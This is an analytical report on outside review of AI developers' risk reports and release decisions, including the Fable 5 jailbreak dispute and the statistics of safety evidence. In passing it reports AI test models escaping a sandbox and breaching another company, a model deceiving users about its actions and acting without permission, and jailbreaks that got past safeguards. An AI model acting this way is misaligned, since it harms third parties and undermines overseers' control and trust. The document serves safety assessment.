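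It may look odd for a reviewer to call the evidence inadequate and accept the conclusion, but the two judgements are compatible. Suppose a reviewer thinks, before opening the report, that there is a 5% chance that the model can automate research in some important field. A staff survey would look reassuring if the model can't do this. But suppose it would also look reassuring 80% of the time if the model can, because the few people surveyed haven't tried the right tasks. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model can do it, given a reassuring survey, is:

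(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 4%

The reviewer is now 96% sure that the conclusion is true, but was 95% sure beforehand. The survey contributed almost nothing.

The difference matters most when the next model arrives. METR's reasons for agreeing were specific to Opus 4.6, but someone who remembers only that METR agreed might accept a similar survey as evidence about a more capable model. A new model would need new evaluations, and it would have no record of public use at launch.

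A weak step in an argument can also become important later. In the May review, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. Six months later, METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, and thought that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The estimate is uncertain, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, gives a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. This doesn't show that METR was wrong to accept the conclusion about Opus 4.6, but a reader who ignored the objection because the conclusion was true would have missed a useful warning.

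In the March review, METR also relied partly on evidence from outside the report. It said it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of ability. The lack of such demonstrations is reasonable evidence about what the model can do, because a customer who got it to automate a whole field would probably have told others.

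The public record is weaker evidence about sabotage. A model that sabotages work successfully may leave no visible incident, and even unconcealed misbehaviour can go unnoticed for a while. Anthropic took more than two months to discover the false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent to the Philadelphia police. The people who assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years made a more extreme version of the mistake of relying on a clean record. METR at least treated the public record as one piece of evidence among several and told readers how the record had affected its confidence.

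METR grades each claim separately on the adequacy of the information, the rigour of the analysis and whether the reviewers agree, which makes these distinctions fairly easy to follow. A news story that reports only whether the reviewers agree can make readers think the developer proved its case.

### When Anthropic's policy requires a review

Anthropic commissioned the pilot review as practice for future obligations under its safety policy. The rules below come from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026. They mention the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who choose some of the company's directors.

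| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| When must Anthropic get a review? | When a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is significantly redacted, or when the Trust requests a review |
| Who picks the reviewers? | Anthropic, after consulting its board and with the Trust's approval |
| Who is eligible? | Experts in evaluating dangerous AI who have reasons to be candid, no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with its staff |
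| What do they see? | The whole report, except anything that Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons; different reviewers may take different sections |
| How long do they have? | Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days |
| What do they publish? | Their views on the information, reasoning and redactions, their disagreements and their recommendations, without confidential details |

A review that the Trust requests can be private. Anthropic says it wants outside review to become a regular practice, but it describes this as an experiment and doesn't promise a review for every report.

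The "highly capable" condition is demanding. Anthropic has to conclude either that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress has undergone a "dramatic acceleration". Dramatic acceleration requires that progress be twice as fast as before, that automation plausibly account for much of the increase, and that the trend be likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

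According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR read its November findings and thought this second condition already looked met. If she is right, the policy requires outside review of any significantly redacted report that covers the models in question. But Anthropic decides whether the threshold has been met. A company that underestimates its models could therefore conclude that it doesn't need a reviewer when a reviewer would be most useful. The Trust could partly remedy this by using its power to request a review.

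The reviewers are entitled to see the report, which gives Anthropic's account of the evidence. The company expects to spend "some time" answering their questions, but the policy doesn't entitle them to raw data or interviews. METR had both for the pilot review, which is more access than the policy now guarantees.

### Reviews of the August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low. Outside experts have since reviewed two of the report's main sections, and a third review was under way in October.

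METR's first review of the August report covered the section on misalignment and appeared on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight and say they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers say they didn't change any of their conclusions in response to its comments. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says METR questions the report's methodology but affirms that the risk is low.

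The second review, of the section on automated research, appeared on 5 November. Anthropic gave the reviewers much deeper access for this one, including a private version of the report and extensive other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models that existed on 15 July. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold". This is more serious than a complaint about a survey, because such a threshold is meant to prompt action while the risk is still low.

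SecureBio took on the review of the chapter about chemical and biological weapons. It had already published a pilot review of the previous report and was still working on the new review in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

METR's two reviews came out 67 and 83 days after the report, well past the 30-day deadline in Anthropic's policy. That deadline applies only to formal reviews, so the delays don't necessarily mean that anyone broke the rules. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review, which suggests that it wasn't a formal review, since formal reviewers can publish anything that isn't confidential.

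Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes Claude's review of the misalignment section. This may help find errors, but it isn't external peer review, and Claude is not a disinterested judge of whether it is misaligned.

### What reviewers can miss

Outside reviewers depend heavily on the developer's honesty and on how well its staff understand their own systems. In the pilot review, METR had to assume for many claims that Anthropic was answering in good faith, and it didn't think its methods would withstand a developer that tried to game the review. An honest developer can also be mistaken. According to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed in the August report that its filters for biological weapons had been off for about 11 months during contractors' conversations with its models. Reviewers who relied on Anthropic's answers could have learned of the gap only if someone at the company knew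 about it and mentioned it.

CNA reports that since October 2026, six METR employees have had roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data and model architecture. This much access should help reviewers because they can look at records themselves instead of asking what they contain.

But the public then has to trust the reviewers more. Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about the acceleration of research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. The argument is plausible, but an outside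 reader can't test it without the redacted details.

Reviewers may also share the assumptions of the people they review. The policy asks for experts who understand how evaluations of dangerous AI can mislead, and many such experts will have learned from the same research as the developer's staff. Their shared expectations can be wrong. For example, thezvi writes that METR's team hadn't expected AI to be speeding up Anthropic's research substantially until the team's own investigation suggested that it was. Specialists from other fields can help, as SecureBio might with biology, but few people outside AI research can judge whether a model could hide its goals from an alignment test.

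Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, which makes experts quoted by CNA worry about independence. METR takes no payment for its reviews, but it needs the companies' cooperation. It agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in each of its first three reviews and again in November. That could be because the risk was low, but a reviewer who always agreed would have reached the same verdicts. METR's objections are better evidence of its independence, especially its statement that it would probably have rejected the conclusion about automated research on the report's evidence alone.

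These reviews usually come too late to affect the release of the models they cover. Anthropic's risk reports cover models that are already in public use, and under the company's policy, executives approve a report before it goes to the board, the Trust and any formal reviewers. Anthropic says it will try to move towards completing external reviews before the board and the Trust do theirs. A review before release could do more good, but it would lack the record of public use that METR relied on for part of its confidence in Opus 4.6.

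## Deployment review: the release decision and the record of use

Deployment review has two parts. In a release review, someone decides whether the evidence justifies the next step, such as letting staff use a model for real work or selling it to the public. In a review of use, after the release, someone checks whether the developer's claims are still true with real users, a few of whom will be trying to do harm. A developer can do one well and the other badly, for example by testing a model for months before launch and then hardly looking at the logs.

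### The release decision

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages a model goes through. During research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in sandboxes, and its most advanced training has no live internet access. Employees then use the model for practical work, and finally people outside the company get access. The model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and OpenAI evaluates the safeguards as well as the model.

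Each time a model moves to a new stage, it gains access and OpenAI gives up some containment. Employees can let a model use the wider internet, Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, so the company relies more on the model's alignment, controls in the surrounding software and live monitoring. Evidence from one stage may therefore be of little use at the next. Months in a sandbox without an escape are good evidence about the sandbox, but a reviewer deciding about staff use needs to know what the model does with access to the company's code.

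OpenAI has also learned not to rely on containment alone. In July 2026, two models it was testing broke out of their isolated environment and breached another company, Hugging Face, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI now monitors its models in most settings, including all internal uses that involve tools.

Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects its recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions. In November OpenAI wrote only that the group "may" review decisions about whether the protections at each stage are sufficient. Anyone examining a particular release should therefore check whether the group saw the evidence and whether leadership followed its advice.

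The policy forbids OpenAI to release a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. For "Critical" capabilities, it also requires safeguards during development. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The case for releasing it therefore depends on its safeguards.

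OpenAI wants to base more of these decisions on safety cases, but it has started with training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, the company calls them an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and not staff use or public release. They don't cover what a safety case for a public release should contain. By November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for any research job in which a model acts as an agent, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

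### A release that OpenAI stopped

In late September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and for telling users what it had done. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about which actions it had taken. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

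GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting when a task got difficult. Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within scope. A reviewer who looked only at the share of tasks completed might have approved the model for the same behaviour that led OpenAI to hold it back.

The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's review can stop a release, which a record of approvals alone couldn't have shown. It is weaker evidence about how safe a model must be to pass. The reported problems were regressions from GPT-6 Astra, and a model can be worse than a predecessor that was already unsafe. GPT-6 Astra did badly in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking challenges, although it usually recognised the simulation. OpenAI also gave up fairly little by holding the new model back, since GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old. A company with no competitive model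 on sale would find the same decision much harder.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 led to a dispute over what its safeguards had to withstand. The company released the same underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 was for general use, and its classifiers passed sensitive requests about hacking or biology to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic considered the underlying model better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people, so the case for selling Fable 5 to everyone depended on its safeguards.

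The evidence before release came mostly from exploit runs. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic first attacked the classifiers itself, then ran an external bug bounty, which pays people to find flaws. The bounty lasted over 1,000 hours and produced no universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and internal teams together spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards and had not found a universal jailbreak either. These figures are Anthropic's own, but FAR.AI's tests, published in July, give them some independent support.

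Anthropic said at launch that it was probably impossible to make the safeguards perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It said it aimed instead to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to catch successful ones through monitoring. For this reason it required that customers' Fable 5 data be kept for 30 days, a change it admitted was unpopular with them.

Shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator announced that they had bypassed the restrictions, and published screenshots of outputs on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information from public sources. The company added that talking the model out of a refusal doesn't switch off the classifiers, which are separate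 systems.

That last point is sound, but it doesn't show whether the classifiers worked in these cases. A chemist could judge from the screenshots whether the answers went beyond public sources, but checking which model wrote them requires access to the logs.

### From Amazon's report to the suspension

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. aicentral's *Investor and Informant* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called senior officials about it on the evening of 11 June, two days after the launch. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but says it isn't clear whether Amazon ran the test for that reason.

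Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and main cloud provider, and it also sells competing models. Those interests might affect which findings Amazon reports and to whom, but they matter much less in judging whether the bypass works, because others can try it.

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from using either model. It couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Accounts of the preceding day conflict. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. A source familiar with the company's position told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to remove the model and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat.

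The government's concern may have gone beyond the technical finding. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. Financial Express also relays a report that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the method. The basis for that suspicion is unclear, and Anthropic disputes it.

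Anthropic obeyed the order but objected that a narrow jailbreak didn't justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. It argued that no leading developer could release a new model under that standard. The argument is strong if the bypass was narrow. Amazon's finding didn't contradict the claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. But officials who learn of a bypass in a model with exceptional hacking ability can't know immediately how far it extends, and a short suspension may be a reasonable way to find out. The suspension becomes harder to defend as weeks pass and the finding still looks minor.

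### The comparison, the fix and the return

Almost all the public technical evidence from the next two weeks comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company tested whether weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Several could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed no hacking ability unique to its most capable models.

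If the results are right, the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers very little. But the results don't show the limit of what the technique could do. Weaker models can find easy vulnerabilities, so they would have matched Fable 5 in this comparison even if the technique also worked on much harder ones. A more direct test would try the technique on vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique allowed only routine defensive work, but it doesn't describe such a test.

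The exploit code is stronger evidence of a safeguard failure than the list of vulnerabilities. In a later post, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. ("Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders.) The classifiers block many low-risk requests as a safety margin, and Anthropic considers the jailbreaks reported by the end of June minor, with most getting no further than this margin. Finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find is low-risk dual use, while developing exploits is high-risk dual use, which Anthropic intends to block. The one exploit therefore looks like a real failure of the safeguard, though probably a harmless one if Haiku 4.5 could write the same code.

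Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its account, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It says that in the remaining cases the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. A persistent attacker would probably get through eventually, so the harmlessness of those answers matters as much as the block rate. The 99% figure covers only the technique Amazon reported, not variations an attacker might devise after reading about the fix.

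The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that the fix, a new classifier, rejects harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and that users had already complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. His statement confirms the approval but doesn't say how strong CAISI found the safeguards. If CAISI did think that the old safeguards were strong, the new classifier may have reduced the overall risk only slightly.

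On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had also promised the government expanded early access to future models, which ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* presents as part of how the dispute ended. The return to service therefore can't be treated as a judgment of the safeguards alone.

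### Scoring a jailbreak

Part of the trouble in June was that Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to measure how severe a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Assessors would use it to score each finding on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
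| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they have | Available tools can already do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | One vulnerability | Many different targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
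| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted reporter | Already public |

The sum of the scores puts the finding at one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic wants each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If each step meant a fourfold increase, one CJS-4 jailbreak would be as serious as 16 at CJS-2. Assessors may raise the level but not lower it. They may raise it, for instance, if no fix is likely soon or if the jailbreak produced a single extremely dangerous output.

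A score of zero for capability gain ends the assessment at CJS-0, however easy or well known the technique is. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is correct, Amazon's finding would presumably be rated CJS-0.

A CJS score also needs a date, because the same finding can score differently over time. Anthropic's example of a falling score is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, because the company assumes that no other tool could find it. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would score zero. Publication raises the discoverability score, since a technique that scored zero while secret gets the maximum once it is online.

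Measuring capability gain against current tools makes sense when deciding whether to suspend a single model, because withdrawing it does little good if attackers can get the same help from five other products. But the method could miss a gradual increase in danger. If several companies release models in turn, and a jailbreak of each gives attackers slightly more help than the last, every finding might get a low score even though attackers end up with far more help than they started with. Assessors could catch this by also scoring each finding against the tools that existed on a fixed date.

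Anthropic also stands to benefit from the use of this axis, because it matches the company's main defence in June. That is a good reason for someone other than the developer to run the comparison with other tools. The axis may still be sound, and capability gain also counts most on the Frontier Model Forum's draft scale.

### What a clean record can prove

After Pliny's announcement, Anthropic said that a review of recent use had found no evidence of anyone getting past its safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. The value of such a statement depends on how much misuse the company would have noticed.

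Suppose a developer detects no misuse in 10 million conversations, and that its monitoring catches 1% of cases. If there were *N* cases and the monitoring caught each one independently, the chance of catching none would be:

0.99^*N*

The probability of a clean record falls to about 5% when the number of misuse cases, *N*, is 300. At the usual 95% confidence level, the clean record is therefore compatible with up to about 300 cases of misuse. This limit depends heavily on the detection rate.

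| Share of cases that monitoring catches | Most cases compatible with no detections (95% confidence) | Chance of no detections if there were 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | Practically zero |
| 10% | 28 | 0.003% |
| 1% | 298 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 2,994 | 90% |

The 10 million conversations don't appear in this calculation. They affect only the rate, which could be as high as one case in about 33,000. If the developer had found nothing in 100 million conversations, the highest plausible rate would be ten times lower, but there could still have been 300 cases. The rate is probably what matters for a minor harm such as rude language, but the number of cases matters more for help with a biological weapon, because even one could be too many.

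Assuming that monitoring is equally likely to catch every case favors the developer. A careless user might set off an alarm within minutes, while a skilled one could evade the monitoring every time. If the monitoring catches half of the careless users and none of the skilled ones, a clean record shows that there were few careless users but puts no upper limit on the number of skilled ones.

A developer can estimate its detection rate by having testers misuse the product through ordinary accounts, without telling the monitoring team, and counting how many the team catches. The estimate will be too high if real attackers hide better than the testers. Any report that no misuse was found should still include the estimate, because without a detection rate, readers can't put an upper limit on the number of cases.

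The lack of public reports gave METR some reassurance about Claude Opus 4.6's abilities, but it provides little here, because people who get help with a crime have good reason to keep quiet.

### What only use can reveal

Even with these limits, the record of use contains evidence that testers can't produce, partly because it covers many more people. A million users who each spent one minute trying to get around a safeguard would put in about 16,700 hours, more than 16 times the 1,000 hours that Anthropic reported as a minimum for its bounty. Most would be less skilled than the bounty hunters, but they would bring ideas and languages that a small group might lack.

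Real users also have purposes that testers didn't think of. According to CBS News, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists from using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and had disrupted an Iran-linked group that tried to get targeting recommendations against US naval forces. Tests before release routinely cover biological weapons, but a tester could easily overlook naval targeting. Each case shows that the threat is real and that the monitoring caught somebody. The number of cases is harder to interpret, since a rise could mean more misuse or better detection.

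Deployment also shows when safeguards get in the way of legitimate work such as debugging, which testers who only attack the safeguards will not discover. Early data showed that at most 5% of Fable 5 sessions fell back to the weaker model. A developer needs complaints and logs from ordinary work to learn how many of those sessions were harmless.

By the time use reveals a problem, the harm may already be done. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise. Suspending a model stops further answers but can't take back an exploit that someone has already copied. Fable 5 was available for about three days before the suspension, and if officials were right about the group linked to China, an adversary had used the bypass by then. Anthropic could at least switch its model off, whereas nobody can withdraw a model whose weights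 people have already downloaded.

Developers can limit the damage by finding problems sooner and fixing them faster. Anthropic has started a programme for researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5, and is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. A useful measure for reviewers is the time from the first report of a bypass to a working fix. For Amazon's finding, that time was at most 19 days, and Fable 5 was offline for nearly all of them. If the model had stayed on sale, attackers could have used the technique for most of that time.

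Releasing a model in stages reduces the harm a mistake can do, but it makes the record of use less informative. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to organisations it trusted, which makes serious misuse unlikely. Months of trouble-free use by those organisations would therefore be poor evidence that the model was safe to give to everyone.

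## Weighing different kinds of evidence for one claim

An assessor may have several results about one claim, such as a clean desk review, an exploit run that broke nothing and a few months of uneventful logs. To combine them, the assessor needs to know how strongly each one supports the claim. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

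A ratio of 1 means the result is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so it shouldn't change anyone's mind. Higher ratios support the claim and lower ones count against it. The reassuring staff survey in the earlier Bayes' rule calculation, for example, has a ratio of only 1.25 (1 / 0.8).

### Two checks on one safeguard

Suppose a developer claims that its safeguard stops novices from getting useful help with task X. Before seeing any evidence, an assessor thinks the claim has a 70% chance of being true. The assessor then orders a desk review and an exploit run, and neither finds a problem. Reviewers sometimes object to a sound safeguard, and testers sometimes mistake a harmless answer for a break. The numbers in this example are invented.

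| Result | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean desk review alone | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 78% |
| Exploit run with no breaks alone | 0.95 | 0.25 | 3.8 | 90% |
| Both, with independent errors | 0.855 | 0.15 | 5.7 | 93% |
| Both, with a shared blind spot | 0.855 | 0.225 | 3.8 | 90% |

The assessor updates by multiplying the odds by the ratio. A 70% chance is odds of 7 to 3, or about 2.33 to 1. Multiplying by 1.5 and then by 3.8 gives about 13.3 to 1, which is 93%.

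Multiplying both ratios is correct only if the two methods err independently. Suppose instead that in 20% of the cases where the claim is false, neither method can detect the flaw. For instance, the reviewers and the testers might both rely on the developer's account of what novices would try, and that account might leave out requests in other languages. Both checks then pass all of these cases. To keep the same overall error rates, the desk review must pass 50% of the other false claims and the exploit run 6.25%. The chance that both pass a false claim is therefore:

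0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.0625 = 0.225

If 22.5% of false claims pass both the exploit run and the desk review, rather than the 15% expected with independent errors, the combined likelihood ratio falls to 3.8, the same as for the exploit run alone. The desk review adds nothing because, among claims that survive the exploit run, it passes 90% of the false ones (0.225 / 0.25) and 90% of the true ones.

More checks of the same kind wouldn't help much. However many checks share this blind spot, a false claim will pass all of them at least 20% of the time, so their combined likelihood ratio can't exceed 5, and confidence can't exceed about 92%. Two imperfect checks with independent errors do better. An assessor with money for one more check should usually spend it on people who work differently and start from different assumptions, such as attackers who write in the missing languages.

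### Multi-legged arguments

Safety engineers call an argument "multi-legged" if it supports one claim with two or more separate lines of evidence. Bloomfield and Littlewood developed the idea in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, drawing on an engineering practice. Designers make software-based systems more dependable by using different designs for the same job, hoping the designs won't all fail together.

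Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied a simplified case mathematically. The claim is that a safety system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. One leg of the argument is 4,602 tests without a failure, which rely on an "oracle" to decide whether each output was correct. The other leg is a formal verification that the software meets its specification, which is worth little if the specification is wrong. Someone who misunderstood what the system should do could easily get both the oracle and the specification wrong.

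With one set of assumed beliefs, verification alone and testing alone each left 12% doubt about the claim, and the two together left 4.5%. That is a large improvement, though multiplying the two doubts would have given 1.4%. With other beliefs, verification alone left 12% doubt, testing alone 7.4% and both together 6.2%, so adding verification to testing reduced the doubt only slightly.

The final doubt can depend heavily on whether the oracle is also wrong when the specification is wrong. In one version of the model, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong. The final doubt is about 0.02% if the oracle is always right in those cases, but 9.8% if it is always wrong in them, even though the test results and the verification are the same.

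Littlewood and Wright also found that favourable evidence can reduce confidence in a claim. In one example, successful tests raised confidence from 80% to 99.96%, but adding a successful verification lowered it to 96.7%. They had assumed that any system would pass verification against a wrong specification, and in this example very few would pass against a correct one. A pass therefore suggested that the specification was wrong, which cast doubt on the oracle and weakened the evidence from the tests. They don't claim that real experts' beliefs would produce this effect, and some of the example's numbers look unrealistic. But similar, simpler reasoning would lead a sensible tester to suspect a broken test if a capable model scored zero on every hacking task, including the trivial ones.

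### Counting the evidence

The number of tests in a report can greatly exaggerate the amount of evidence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind had used 11 tasks to test the model's situational awareness, roughly its ability to understand its own circumstances and act on that knowledge. In nine of them, the model had to realise that it couldn't finish without changing a configuration file. A single weakness unrelated to situational awareness, such as poor tool use, could make a model fail all nine, so the reviewers didn't count the tasks as 11 independent pieces of evidence.

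They concluded that the results gave moderate support to the claim that the model doesn't reliably show these behaviours, but only weak support to DeepMind's broader claim that the model lacks the awareness needed to cause harm in deployment.

Large sets of prompts have similar problems. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies a standard statistical correction for prompts that come in families of paraphrases. If each family has 25 prompts and the results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, then 1,000 prompts provide only as much evidence as about 290 independent ones. Kaur counts 100 messages from an expert as one trial if each message builds on the last reply. To run a second trial, the expert would have to start from scratch.

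The strength of the evidence from an attack campaign depends on how much its success rate differs between safe and unsafe models, so a high success rate alone isn't enough. Kaur imagines a campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the result favours safety by 9 to 1. If a campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones fails, the ratio is only 1.5 to 1. Even five independent failures of the second campaign would give a combined ratio of about 7.6 to 1, less than a single failure of the first.

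Testers can estimate such rates with a positive control, a model they know has the dangerous ability. In the worked example, they could run the same exploit tests on safeguards with planted flaws and count how often the tests miss the flaws. That would give some basis for the figure of 0.25. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. Even a reported rate could be too high for the real target if it recognises the test and behaves better than the control did.

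### When one failure outweighs many passes

Suppose the testers in the worked example had reported a break. The probability of such a report is 0.05 if the claim is true and 0.75 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 to 15. Confidence in the claim would fall from 70% to 13%, and a clean desk review would then raise it only to 19%.

The remaining confidence depends on the possibility that the testers made a mistake, so the assessor should have the break checked. A genuine counterexample would disprove the claim, and even a thousand clean results would then show only that the flaw is hard to find.

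A weak argument for a claim, such as the one METR reviewed in May 2026, isn't evidence against it.

Claims about rates are an exception to the rule that failures outweigh passes. Suppose an assessor wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers to 1% or 0.5% of dangerous prompts, and tries 520 prompts, the size of the widely used benchmark AdvBench. Kaur calculates that finding no harmful answers would favour the lower rate by about 14 to 1. Finding one would still favour the lower rate, by about 7 to 1, because a 1% rate would produce about five harmful answers on average.

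If the two candidate rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, one harmful answer would favour the higher rate by about 1.5 to 1, and a clean run would favour the lower one by about 1.3 to 1, so either result would be weak evidence. The assessor therefore needs to know whether the developer is claiming "never" or "rarely", and how rarely, before deciding what one failure means.

### The dispute over numbers

In a real assessment, many of the probabilities would be guesses. In a NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) wrote that they knew of little evidence that any proposed technique would give safety practitioners trustworthy results. Supporters of these techniques had usually shown an example in which the calculation gave a plausible answer, but hadn't run controlled experiments or compared their results with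 the historical record.

Graydon and Holloway changed some of those examples and got implausible answers. In one example, the argument for a system's safety relied on a complete list of hazards. When they cut confidence in that list from 99.9% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90% to 86%.

Bloomfield and Rushby's *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) replies that most such failures come from applying calculations to logically unsound arguments. In their method, assessors look for objections and resolve them, then check the logic, and only then estimate probabilities. They would reject the argument with the hopeless hazard list before calculating anything. Their earlier *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) treats probability as one of four perspectives on confidence, alongside logical soundness, counter-arguments and remaining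 risks.

They also point out that words can mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people interpreted "fair chance" differently, which contributed to its failure. But they acknowledge that numbers can do harm too. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' serious concerns about the shuttle's O-ring seals in cold weather.

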